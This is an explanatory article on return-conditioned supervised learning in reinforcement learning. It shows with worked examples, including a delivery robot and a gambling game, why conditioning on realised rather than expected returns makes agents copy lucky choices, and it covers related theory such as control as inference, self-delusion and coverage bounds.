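# Conditioning agents on expected rather than realised outcomes

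## Asking an agent for an outcome

Conditioning an agent on an outcome means training it to act on a request for a result. The user asks for, say, a total score of 10, and the agent takes the actions that tended to come before a score of 10 in past data. The technique belongs to reinforcement learning, in which programs learn to make sequences of decisions from numerical rewards. The usual method is to label each past action with the score that followed. But scores depend partly on chance, so a good score can follow a poor decision. The alternative is to label each action with the score that behaviour of that kind would earn on average.

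### States, policies and returns

A delivery robot has to carry a parcel from a depot to a customer, either along a canal path or over a drawbridge. It earns 12 points on delivery and loses 1 point for every minute on the way. The canal path always takes 6 minutes. The bridge route takes 2 minutes if the drawbridge is down and 12 if it is up. The drawbridge is up half the time, at random, and the robot cannot see it from the depot.

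The robot is the *agent* and everything it deals with is the *environment*. The *state* is the situation in which the robot decides, here standing at the depot with a parcel, and the *action* is its choice of route. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in states, and the rule may be random, like tossing a coin between the two routes. One run from depot to customer is an *episode*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, or from a given step to the end of the episode. The canal path gives a return of 12 − 6 = 6. The bridge gives 12 − 2 = 10 on a good day and 12 − 12 = 0 on a bad one.

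A policy's *expected return* is the average return it would obtain over many episodes. It is 6 for a robot that always takes the canal path and 5 for one that always takes the bridge. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which here is always taking the canal path.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the standard definitions of three quantities based on this average. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

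Suppose the robot's old controller tossed a fair coin at the depot, and its logs are the only data. That controller is the *behaviour policy*, the policy (or mixture of policies) that produced the training data. Under it, Q is 6 for the canal and 5 for the bridge, and V is 5.5, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. Advantages always average to zero when weighted by how often the policy takes each action, because V is the average of Q under the same weights. The simplest way to estimate any of these numbers is to average the returns of many episodes. A single episode gives a poor estimate, because a trip over the bridge returns either 10 or 0, while the average is 5.

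### The recipe

*Return-conditioned supervised learning* (RCSL) starts from logs like these. The designer labels each logged action with the return that followed it, then trains a model to predict the action from the state and the label. To use the model, someone supplies a *target return*, usually a high one, and the agent takes the action the model predicts for the current state and target. As rewards come in, the software subtracts them from the target, so the target is always the return still to be collected.

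What the model learns is a conditional probability, P(a | s, R): how often the behaviour policy took action a in state s, among the occasions when a return of R followed. With few states and actions, nobody needs a neural network for this. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a ratio of counts. The number of stretches of past experience that began in state s, earned R and opened with action a goes on top, and the number that began in s and earned R, whatever the opening action, goes below. (They also fix the length of the stretch, so that a command reads "this much reward in this many steps".)

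A hundred episodes of the coin-tossing controller would contain about 50 canal trips with a return of 6, 25 bridge trips with 10 and 25 with 0. All the episodes that returned 10 went over the bridge, so a request for 10 sends the robot to the bridge with probability 1. A request for 6 sends it along the canal. A request for 8 matches nothing in the log, and the ratio becomes 0/0. Such gaps are one reason to train a network instead of counting episodes. In an example from Srivastava and colleagues, an agent that has seen a few hits of a ball, with known strength and speed, should be able to work out that a higher speed takes a harder hit, even if it has never reached that speed.

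The recipe handles bad data differently from plain imitation. A model that imitates the whole log reproduces the old controller, including its coin toss. When the return is an extra input, poor episodes serve as examples of how to do poorly, and the model can distinguish them from the good ones.

### Where the recipe came from

*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed making reward an input and action the output, the reverse of a value function, which predicts reward from a state and an action. In Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, the agent receives a command such as "get so much reward within so much time" and outputs an action. A companion paper by Srivastava and colleagues made this work in practice. Their agent begins with random actions and stores the best episodes so far. It trains on those, then gives itself new commands, with a target return drawn from between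 the average return of its top episodes and one standard deviation above it. It adds the resulting episodes to the store and repeats the loop.

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) presented nearly the same algorithm at the same time in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*. They argued that a mediocre episode is a bad example of how to maximise reward but an optimal example of how to get a mediocre return. One version of their algorithm conditions on the return, and the other on an estimate of the advantage, computed by subtracting a learned value of the state from the return the episode earned. The advantage version worked better, but they acknowledged that their results still fell significantly short of the best reinforcement learning methods of the day.

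Two years later, *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) closed much of that gap in *offline* reinforcement learning, where agents learn from data collected in advance. Chen and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the next action from sequences of states, actions and returns still to come. On simulated walking and running tasks it averaged 74.7 on a scale where 100 is an expert, against 63.9 for conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading value-based method. It also beat CQL on the Atari game Breakout, but did far worse on Qbert (15.4 against 104.2). They also tested it in a small grid world where the agent earns a reward for reaching a door only if it picked up a key two rooms earlier. The training data was 1,000 episodes of random wandering, which succeeded 3.1% of the time. When asked for success, the transformer succeeded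 71.8% of the time, against 13.1% for CQL.

Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, then found that little of this needed a transformer. A plain two-layer network was competitive in every group of tasks they tried, provided they chose its size and regularisation carefully. They also described the whole family of methods in one framework, which they called "reinforcement learning via supervised learning". The model maximises the sum of log π(a | s, ω) over all logged steps, where ω can be any outcome computed from the rest of the episode, such as a place the agent later reached or the average reward it then earned. They found these methods comparatively weak on data from random behaviour, which is slightly at odds with the key-and-door result.

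*DT-JEPA* (2026) lists later methods in this line that condition on demonstrations, future states and other statistics of an episode. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the sequence-modelling approach alongside older families of methods.

RCSL was appealing largely because it doesn't require learning a value function. The common way to learn one moves the estimate for one state towards the reward received plus the estimate for the next state. Both estimates come from the same function, so its errors can compound, and with neural networks the process can diverge. Offline data makes this worse, because a policy tuned to a flawed value function favours the actions that function overvalues, and no new experience corrects the errors. RCSL computes its labels once from the log, then uses ordinary supervised training, which engineers already know how to run. It also copes well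 with late rewards. When Chen and colleagues held back all reward until the end of the episode, CQL's score on a one-legged hopping robot fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while Decision Transformer's fell only from 107.6 to 107.3.

But the value function is also an average over many possible futures, and this averaging is how ordinary reinforcement learning cancels out luck. Without a value function, luck isn't cancelled out unless another part of the method does it.

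### What happened and what would happen on average

The robot's log can carry either of two labels.

| Logged episode | Share of log | Realised return | Expected return of that route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canal path | 50% | 6 | 6 |
| Bridge, drawbridge down | 25% | 10 | 5 |
| Bridge, drawbridge up | 25% | 0 | 5 |

*Realised-return conditioning* uses the third column, the return each episode happened to get. *Expected-return conditioning* uses the fourth, an estimate of the average return from similar behaviour. The two kinds of bridge trip involved the same decision, but only the fourth column gives them the same label. If a user requests 10, a model trained on the third column takes a route that averages 5. The highest label in the fourth column is 6, and a model trained on that column takes the canal when 6 is requested.

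The recipe's inventors knew about the difference. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the return in their commands is not an expected value, unlike the return a value function predicts. Their method for choosing evaluation targets assumes that a return achieved once can very probably be achieved again, and they left environments with arbitrary randomness to later work. In their conclusion, Chen and colleagues suggested conditioning on distributions of returns in environments where chance matters.

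Schmidhuber went furthest. His 2019 report already has a version that maps desired *expected* rewards to actions. It keeps a running average of the immediate reward for each action in each state, and labels a past episode with the sum of those averages along its path. This removes luck in the rewards but not luck in where the agent ends up. Finding the drawbridge down is luck of the second kind. Once the robot had found it down, every reward on the trip was certain, so the label would still be 10. For such cases Schmidhuber turned to dynamic programming, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. He acknowledged that this brings back central parts of traditional reinforcement learning.

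*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) centres on this distinction. A realised return depends on both the agent's behaviour and chance events in the environment. If the environment's probabilities are fixed, the expected return of the behaviour in an episode depends only on that behaviour, so an agent can reliably achieve it.

"Behaviour like it" can be defined in more than one way. Suppose the robot could either wait or turn back when it finds the drawbridge up. Q under the behaviour policy fixes only the first choice, the bridge, and averages over whatever the old controller tended to do afterwards. Paster and colleagues instead group whole episodes by how the agent behaved, and label each episode with its group's average return. If the log came from one careful and one careless controller, setting out over the bridge could then get two different labels. When each episode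 has only one decision, as in the table, the two methods agree.

One might call this average the *intended* outcome, as opposed to the one that occurred. "Intended" here refers only to the average, not to the agent's state of mind. A robot that picks its route by tossing a coin has no particular aim in taking the bridge, but the intended outcome of taking it is still 5.

### What a user may want from a target

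Someone who enters a target return may simply want the agent to do as well as it can. The right test is then its average return, whatever the target was. Most of the early experiments used targets this way, although Srivastava and colleagues describe the goal of training as following commands rather than maximising expected return.

Another user wants the result to match the request. A game designer, for example, might need an opponent of middling strength, and a score far above the target would be as much a failure as one far below. Chen and colleagues tested for this by varying the target over a wide range. Achieved returns rose with requested ones on every task, and on some the two rose almost exactly together. When chance affects the outcome, a match can mean that the average return equals the target or that each return is close to it. If the user asks the delivery robot for 5, the bridge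 averages exactly 5 but misses by 5 points on every trip, while the canal averages 6 and never misses by more than 1. Paster and colleagues call squared error a reasonable choice for comparing target and achieved return, and by that measure the canal scores 1 and the bridge 25.

Whether a gamble is a mistake depends on what the user needs, which a target of 10 alone does not specify. If the parcel is medicine that must arrive within ten minutes, only the canal is acceptable. If it is a document that becomes worthless after three minutes, the bridge is the right choice despite its lower average, because it succeeds half the time and the canal never does. Schmidhuber's report includes a suitable form of command, "obtain more than this reward", which sets a threshold rather than an exact amount.

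## Why conditioning on realised returns copies lucky choices

When the delivery robot is asked for a return of 10 and crosses the bridge, the bridge trips that returned 0 don't affect its choice, because they are labelled 0. Bayes' rule, the formula for reversing a conditional probability, shows how this can happen in any task where chance affects the return.

### The formula behind the learned policy

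The conditional probability that RCSL learns, P(a | s, R), splits into simpler parts. Let β(a | s) stand for how often the behaviour policy took action a in state s, whatever return followed. By Bayes' rule,

P(a | s, R) = β(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s).

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) show in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* that RCSL learns this policy when it has unlimited data. The first factor is the probability that the old controller takes the action in state s. The second is the probability that the action leads to the requested return. The denominator, which is the probability of that return from state s under the old controller, only scales the results so that they add up to 1. For the robot, a request for 10 gives the bridge a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1 and the canal path a probability of 0.5 ×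 0 / 0.25 = 0.

The denominator is the same for every action, so an action scores well if the old controller took it often and it often produces the requested return. The action's average return, Q(s, a) = Σ R × P(R | s, a), plays no part, because it is a sum over all possible returns and the formula uses the probability of only one of them. Suppose a raised drawbridge gave the robot a return of −1,000 instead of 0. The bridge would then average −495, but the robot would still cross it every time it was asked for 10.

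### Two losing bets and a sure thing

Paster and colleagues illustrate the problem with a gambling game in which each episode is a single choice among three actions. Two are bets with equal chances of winning and losing. The large bet wins 5 or loses 15, so it averages −5, and the small bet wins 1 or loses 6, so it averages −2.5. The safe action always pays 1. The behaviour policy picks each action a third of the time, so its average return is about −2.17.

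Suppose the user requests 1, the best average that any policy can reach. A return of 1 never follows the large bet, follows the small bet half the time and always follows the safe action. Its overall probability in the log is 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/2. The formula then gives:

- large bet: (1/3 × 0) / (1/2) = 0
- small bet: (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1/3
- safe action: (1/3 × 1) / (1/2) = 2/3

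So the agent takes the small bet one time in three. Its average return is 1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 = −0.17, although it could get 1 every time by not betting.

This is a poor result even for a user who wants a return of exactly 1. The safe action returns 1 every time, while the conditioned agent misses by 7 points in one episode out of six. Here, a third of the episodes that returned 1 are examples of a worse way to get it, contrary to Kumar, Peng and Levine's argument that any episode is an optimal example of how to get the return it got.

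The agent could always take the most probable action instead of choosing at random in these proportions, but whether this works depends on how often the old controller took each action. It works in this log because the safe action has the higher probability. If the old controller had taken the small bet more than twice as often as the safe action, the small bet would have the higher probability and the agent would always take it.

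Requesting 5, the top payout, gives a worse result. Only the large bet can pay 5, so P(5 | s, a) is 1/2 for that bet and 0 for the other two actions. The overall probability of a 5 is 1/6, so the formula gives the large bet a probability of (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/6) = 1. The agent therefore always makes the large bet, which is the worst bet in the game.

| Return requested | Large bet | Small bet | Safe action | Average return obtained |
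|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | −0.17 |
| −6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2.5 |
| −15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

Requests for the best and the worst possible results lead to identical behaviour, because the same bet can produce both. In the table, conditioning on a high return can also leave the agent worse off than the policy it learned from (−5 against −2.17). Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, found more generally that labelling experience with the outcome it achieved and then imitating it does not necessarily improve the policy.

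Results from trained networks roughly match the arithmetic. Paster and colleagues trained Decision Transformer on 100,000 steps of random play in this game. With the most favourable target, it averaged −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.24 over three training runs. CQL, which learns values, averaged 1.0 after training on the same data. The game is now a common illustration, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses it to explain why return conditioning needs stronger assumptions than methods that compute values.

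### Rare jackpots and bad habits

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compares a sure return of 10 with a gamble that returns 100 with 1% probability and 0 otherwise. Only the gamble ever produces 100, so an agent asked for 100 gambles every time, however rarely the old controller did. It averages 1, when it could have had 10. Yang and colleagues call such a policy *inconsistent* with its condition, because its average return doesn't match the 100 the user requested.

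In that example the target is ten times what any policy can average. A much smaller excess can be just as harmful. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice between a sure payment slightly below 1 and a tiny chance of 1. Say the sure payment is 0.99 and the chance is 1%. An agent asked for a return of 0.99 takes the sure payment. Raising the target by 0.01, to 1, makes it take the gamble, which pays 0.01 on average.

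Choosing the target more carefully fixes the jackpot and near-miss examples, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give another in which no target works. A good action returns 1 with probability 0.99 and otherwise 0, while a bad action returns 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. (The paper uses a general small number ε in place of 0.01.) The old controller took the good action only 1% of the time. It therefore took the good action and got 1 with probability 0.01 × 0.99, and took the bad action and got 1 with probability 0.99 × 0.01. These are equal, so an agent asked for 1 chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5, whereas always choosing the good action would average 0.99. The only other return in the log is 0, and an agent asked for 0 picks the bad action almost every time.

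In this last case, the good action is 99 times as likely to produce a 1, but the old controller chose the bad action 99 times as often, which cancels that advantage. If the bad action never produced a 1, conditioning on a 1 would rule it out, however often the old controller chose it. An occasional lucky 1 is enough to make the old controller's preference matter again. Each action's outcome is within 1% of being certain, so a little randomness can do a lot of harm, though the same paper also gives a bound on the harm in nearly deterministic environments.

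### The missing losses

Filtering the log by its results changes the odds it shows. Suppose we keep only the episodes of the gambling game that ended with a positive return. Half of the remaining episodes are safe actions, a quarter are large bets and a quarter are small bets. In this filtered log, the large bet returns 5 every time and the small bet is exactly as good as the safe action because, as Paster and colleagues put it in their summary of the work, the filter throws out all the bad outcomes of playing the slot machine. The bets still lose half the time in the actual game, so an agent that imitates the filtered log averages −1.375.

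The same point holds for episodes with many steps. Once one conditions on a return of R, the probability of a whole episode is a product of two kinds of factor, one of each kind for every step:

- P(action | history, R), the probability of the action given what has happened so far and the final return
- P(next state | history, action, R), the probability of what the environment does next, given the same things

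RCSL copies the first kind. When the agent runs, though, the environment draws the next state from P(next state | state, action), which does not depend on R. This distribution differs from the one conditioned on R if R carries information about the environment's transitions. For example, the drawbridge was down in every logged bridge trip that returned 10, but the chance that it will be down on the robot's next trip is 1/2.

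Paster and colleagues proved that an RCSL agent with unlimited data reliably achieves a target if and only if knowing the target does not change the probabilities of the environment's moves. A realised return usually does not meet this condition when chance affects the outcome, but the group averages that their method, ESPER, uses as labels can. Yang and colleagues describe the goal as maximising over what the policy controls and averaging over what it does not, whereas conditioning on a high realised return in effect maximises over both.

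Training only on successful episodes filters in the same way. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, observes that this selects for "lucky draws" from the environment as well as good actions, and that a policy trained to imitate those actions cannot reproduce the luck.

Other players' mistakes count as luck too. Paster and colleagues had agents play Connect Four against an opponent that usually plays optimally but has a 20% chance of failing to use the rightmost column. Some of the training games came from a policy that always plays in that column, which works if the opponent doesn't block it. The return-conditioned agent sometimes played as if the opponent would make this mistake. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) raises the same concern that a high return in the log may reflect a weak adversary, while the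 agent may later face a stronger one.

### Why more data does not help

The Bayes formula gives the wrong answer however large the log is. Among the episodes that returned 1, the share of small bets might be a quarter or a half in a log of 30 gambling episodes, but it will be almost exactly a third in a log of 30 million. More data brings the model closer to that wrong answer, and a larger network can only fit the same probabilities more precisely.

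Paster and colleagues tested this on a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles together and new tiles appear at random. The agent earned 1 for making a 128 tile and nothing otherwise. They trained agents on between 5% and 100% of a log of 5 million steps, collected from a mixture of random play and an expert policy. The return-conditioned agent won about 60% of its games at best, and more data made no difference. ESPER came closer to its target as the data grew, and could win about 80%. The log therefore contained the information needed to play better, but the agent conditioned on realised returns did not learn it.

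More data can even make the agent's choices worse if the designer sets the target to the highest return in the log, as people often do. In the earlier example with a 1% chance of 100, if the old controller took the gamble 20 times, the log has an 18% chance of containing a win. Without a win, the highest return in the log is the sure 10, and a target of 10 produces the right action. If the controller took the gamble 500 times, the chance of a win in the log is above 99%, and a win raises the target to 100, which makes the agent gamble.

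### Optimism in control as inference

The same error appears in *control as inference*, which treats decisions as a probability problem by assuming that an episode went well and inferring which actions it probably contained. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives the standard account. Each time step gets a yes-or-no variable called *optimality*, which is "yes" with probability e^r, where r is the reward at that step. (Rewards must not be positive, since a probability cannot exceed 1, but one can ensure this by subtracting the maximum reward from each.) One then conditions on a "yes" at every step.

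In control as inference, the probability of an episode is proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by e to the power of its total reward. This keeps every episode but gives high-reward ones exponentially more weight, whereas RCSL keeps only the episodes with the requested return. Russo calls the two closely related in spirit.

When the environment is deterministic, this works well. Levine shows that the value of an action is then its reward plus the value of the state it leads to, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), as in ordinary dynamic programming. When the next state is random, exact inference gives

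Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[e^V(s′)],

where E is the average over possible next states. Averaging the exponentials lets the best outcome dominate, even if much worse ones are just as likely. Levine warns that an agent using these values may take extremely risky actions as long as they have some chance of a high reward.

The delivery robot shows how large the effect is. If we treat each trip as one step with one total reward, the canal path has a value of 6. The bridge has a value of log(½e^10 + ½e^0), or about 9.3, although its average reward is 5. Under inference, the robot chooses actions with probability proportional to e^Q, so it takes the bridge 96% of the time. For the gamble with a 1% chance of 100, the formula gives about 95.4, although the average is 1.

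This again happens because conditioning on optimality applies to the whole episode, so it also changes the transition probabilities, which the agent does not choose. Given that the robot took the bridge and that the trip was "optimal", the probability that the drawbridge was down rises from 50% to more than 99.99%. In Levine's interpretation, the calculation lets the agent influence the environment's randomness, with a penalty that grows as the probabilities move away from the true ones. The agent would use this influence to remove the bad outcomes of risky actions.

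The standard repair is to forbid this. One looks for the policy that best matches the high-reward distribution of episodes while holding the transition probabilities at their true values. Levine shows that this is a form of variational inference, in which one approximates a difficult distribution by the closest member of a simpler family. The value of an action becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)],

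with an ordinary average over next states. The bridge is now worth 5 and the canal path 6, and the robot takes the bridge 27% of the time. This remaining share has nothing to do with luck. The method deliberately rewards some randomness in the policy, and one can reduce it by scaling up the rewards. If every reward is five times as large, the repaired method takes the bridge less than 1% of the time. The unrepaired method goes the other way and takes it practically always.

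RCSL has no direct equivalent of this repair. Holding the transition probabilities fixed means averaging over possible next states, which requires a model of the environment or a learned value function, and RCSL has neither.

### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

Models trained to predict actions are also subject to a different error, which people sometimes confuse with the problem of luck. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls it *self-delusion*. The paper's simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize worth 1 and the other with a frog worth −1. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. The log records which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

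A model trained on this log correctly predicts that the expert opens each box half the time and that whichever box the expert opens will hold the prize. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random, treats the choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts a prize with certainty. The true probability is 1/2, because a random choice carries no information about which box holds the prize.

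Ortega and colleagues fix this by treating the model's own actions as *interventions*, a term from the theory of causation for changes imposed from outside. The model may learn from what happens after its action, but not from the fact that it took the action. In the box example, this brings the predicted chance of a prize back to 1/2.

They also compared the two treatments in a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The model has to imitate the expert without knowing which machine is best. When the model counted its own past choices as evidence, two of three twenty-round runs settled mostly on a wrong machine. When it treated them as interventions, all three runs found the best one. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains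 the result. If the model plays machine 3 and loses, the loss cuts the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third. But if the model counts the choice as the expert's, the choice multiplies those odds by six, so they double overall despite the loss.

Self-delusion occurs only when the expert whose actions were logged used information that the model can't observe. The gambling game has no such information, because the old policy chose at random and the agent's situation is the same in every episode. Treating past actions as interventions would not help in that game, because the agent makes only one choice and has no past actions.

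Expected-return labels don't prevent self-delusion. Every box the expert opened held the prize, so the average return in the log is 1 for either box. An agent conditioned on an expected return of 1 will therefore pick a box at random and average 0. Averages from a log are reliable estimates of an action's expected return only if the logged actions did not depend on something the agent cannot observe.

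Ortega and colleagues point out that this error has the same form as self-delusion, in which an agent treats its own earlier actions as evidence about hidden facts. The user's choice of target carries no information about hidden facts either, but a model that conditions on a return of 10 treats the 10 as evidence that the drawbridge is down. A return-conditioned agent trained on an expert's log can make both errors at once.

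*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes another error, which makes agents too cautious. In its example card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, a first diamond leads to a win only a quarter of the time, because most of them play a heart later. A model trained on their games and conditioned on winning therefore starts with a heart two times out of three. Yet after a first diamond, the same model would play two more diamonds and win every time. Its first move reflects later mistakes that the players it learned from made, but that it would not make itself.

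Douglas and colleagues show that repeatedly retraining the model on its own games removes both this error and self-delusion, while adding more of the same data removes neither. In the card game, each retraining doubles the odds of a diamond over a heart in the first round, from 1:2 to 1:1 to 2:1 and so on. Their proof assumes that each episode either succeeds or fails. With numerical returns, the result depends on which return the agent requests. In the gambling game, an agent that keeps requesting 1 and retraining makes the small bet a third of the time at first, then a fifth, then a ninth. An agent that keeps requesting 5 makes the large bet in every round of retraining, because no other action ever pays 5.

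## When realised returns are safe to use

In a deterministic task, repeating the actions of an episode that returned 10 will return 10 again. Realised returns are then sound labels, and they are the easiest to get because the builder can read them from the log. Before choosing a method, a builder should therefore find out how random the task is and how often the log contains the return that users will request. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a bound on an RCSL agent's error that depends on these two quantities.

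### A bound on the shortfall

Their theorem covers tasks of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so the largest possible return is H. It describes an agent trained on unlimited data, under three assumptions:

- Return coverage: from every starting state, at least a fraction α of the logged episodes obtained the return that the user requests there.
- Near-deterministic dynamics: in every state, each action has one usual result (a reward and a next state), and anything else happens with probability at most ε.
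- A consistently updated target: after each reward, the software subtracts that reward from the target, as RCSL agents normally do.

The agent's average return then falls short of the target by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

In a 10-step task where 5% of the logged episodes obtained the target return, the bound is 0.01 × 22 × 100 = 22 if one step in 100 has an unusual result. The theorem then guarantees nothing, because no return in this task can exceed 10. If only one step in 10,000 has an unusual result, the bound is 0.22, and the agent will come close to its target.

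Accidents can lower the agent's return in two ways. While the agent runs, the probability of an accident somewhere in the H steps is at most εH, and an accident loses it at most H points, so the expected loss is at most εH². The term with 1/α comes from accidents in the log. Suppose 5% of all episodes obtained the target return, and an accident at some step happens 1% of the time and always leads to that return. Then a fifth of the agent's examples of that return came from accidents.

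For the 10-step task, reducing the bound to 1, a tenth of the largest return, requires an ε of about one in 2,200. Longer tasks require even less randomness. With the same coverage and 1,000 steps, a common length in tests with simulated walking robots, reducing the bound to a tenth of the largest return requires an ε of about one in 220,000.

These are worst-case figures. Under the theorem, a gust that moves a robot by a millimetre counts as an accident, just like one that knocks it over. In a task with slight noise at every step, ε is therefore close to 1 and the bound is useless, even though an agent may do well there. But the shortfall can also come close to the bound. For example, a one-step task might have a single action that gives a reward of 1 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. If the user requests a return of 1, the coverage is 0.01, the bound is 0.01 × (100 + 2) = 1.02, and the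 true shortfall is 0.99.

The result is much stronger when ε is exactly zero. The agent is then optimal if its target in each starting state is the best return available from that state and the log contains that return at least once.

The theorem describes a single round of training on a fixed log. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) studied agents that keep retraining on their own episodes, in tasks with finitely many states and with unlimited data. They proved that if a task is close enough to deterministic, its randomness lowers the agent's performance only slightly after any finite number of rounds. For endless retraining, they needed extra conditions or a version of the algorithm that mixes some random actions into every round. Performance can be less stable around tasks that are already random. In one of their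 examples, an arbitrarily small change in the environment's probabilities makes the agent's success rate jump.

### A target that the log barely supports

An example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues shows how much depends on coverage. An agent chooses between a certain return of 0.99 and a 1% chance of a return of 1, and raising its target from 0.99 to 1 ruins its performance. Suppose the old controller chose each option half the time.

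| Target | Coverage α | Bound on the shortfall | Actual shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 2.02 | 0.99 |

The environment is equally random in both rows, but the higher target is a hundred times rarer in the log, and every episode that reached it did so by luck. Asking for the highest return in the log carries this risk because that return is often rare. Lowering the target solves the problem here, but not in the earlier example, where the old controller rarely used the good action.

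### Deterministic tasks that need too much data

When ε is zero, the bound is zero however small α is, but only because the theorem assumes unlimited data. For a log of N episodes, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a further bound on the error from limited data, which is proportional to 1/α and inversely proportional to the fourth root of N. If the target return is half as common, the same guarantee therefore requires sixteen times as many episodes.

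α can be extremely small. In another of their examples, the agent first chooses between a good branch, which gives 1 point per step, and a poor branch, which gives half a point per step. It keeps receiving points until the first time it chooses not to collect. The old controller picked each branch half the time, then chose to collect at each step with probability 10% in the good branch and 50% in the poor one.

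Suppose the task has 20 steps. A return of 4 requires four collections in the good branch, which happens about 1 time in 10,000, or eight in the poor branch, which happens about 1 time in 256. So an agent asked for 4 picks the poor branch about 39 times out of 40. Only a return above 10 rules out the poor branch, and fewer than 1 in 10 billion logged episodes have a return that high. In general, for a task with H steps, the number of episodes needed to see such a return grows like 10 to the power of H/2.

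The old controller is the only source of randomness in this task. A method that learns values would need perhaps a hundred episodes, because the log only has to include each kind of step, and the rarest, collecting in the good branch, occurs in one episode in 20. The method can then calculate that collecting repeatedly is best, even if the old controller never did so in the log.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same weakness in trained networks. They simulated a point moving on a plane with a goal in the middle, and trained agents on random walks that drifted towards the top right. When the reward faded with distance from the goal, the RCSL agents did well. When they put a ring around the goal and subtracted a point for every step inside it, almost no walk had a positive return, and the RCSL agents never learned to achieve one.

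### Joining pieces of different episodes

Sometimes the log contains every part of a good episode, but never all in the same episode. Combining parts from different episodes is called *stitching*. Suppose one group of logged trips starts at a depot. Half of these trips go to a dead end and half go to a junction, where they always take the wrong road, so every trip in the group has a return of 0. A second group reaches the junction from somewhere else, takes the correct road and has a return of 1.

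An RCSL agent at the depot can't use the second group. No trip from the depot returned 1, so a request for 1 matches nothing. If the user requests 0, the agent goes to the junction half the time and then, with its target still 0, takes the wrong road. A value-based method learns from the second group that the junction is worth 1, so it learns to go there from the depot.

This weakness remains even in a fully deterministic task with unlimited data, so luck does not cause it. Removing luck from the labels does not supply the missing episodes.

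A model that sees the whole history, as Decision Transformer does, can be worse at stitching than one that sees only the current state. At the junction, its history still includes the depot, and no trip with that history took the right road. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this in their simulated plane. When the logged movements from the start happened to lead towards the other group's route, a plain network that saw only the current state did almost as well as the value-based methods, while Decision Transformer failed completely. When the researchers added episodes that left the start in another direction, the plain network failed too, which suggests it had only been following the most common movement.

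Value learning may not be the only way to stitch. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) compares methods that update one state's value from the next state's with methods that learn from complete episodes. The complete-episode methods also stitched, often about as well, and larger networks helped. The agents pursued goals, such as moving objects into place, rather than target returns, so the result may not apply to RCSL.

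### Why the usual benchmarks hide the problem

Researchers have mostly tested return-conditioned agents on simulated walking robots and Atari games. Paster and colleagues point out that these tasks are deterministic or nearly so, and that an agent can solve a deterministic task by replaying a sequence of actions that worked once. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, say the same of Atari. Some versions of the games add randomness with "sticky actions", sometimes repeating the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose. Barsainyan and colleagues consider this too narrow a test because an agent that copes with one kind of randomness may not cope with another. Decision Transformer's good scores on walking and Breakout are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on tasks where luck matters.

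Many benchmarks vary the starting state. In a common robot-arm task, for instance, the simulator puts a cube in a new position each time. This doesn't make realised returns unsafe, because the agent sees the cube before it acts, and the theorem restricts only what happens after the start.

Realised returns would be safe to use for the delivery robot if it could see the drawbridge from the depot. "Bridge down" and "bridge up" would then be two different starting states, with targets of 10 and 6, and the robot could meet the right target every time. A fixed target of 10 would still fail when the bridge is up, because no such trip ever returned 10. But the robot can't see the drawbridge from the depot, so the bridge's position counts as luck, even though it was settled before the robot set out.

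### Comparisons with value-based methods

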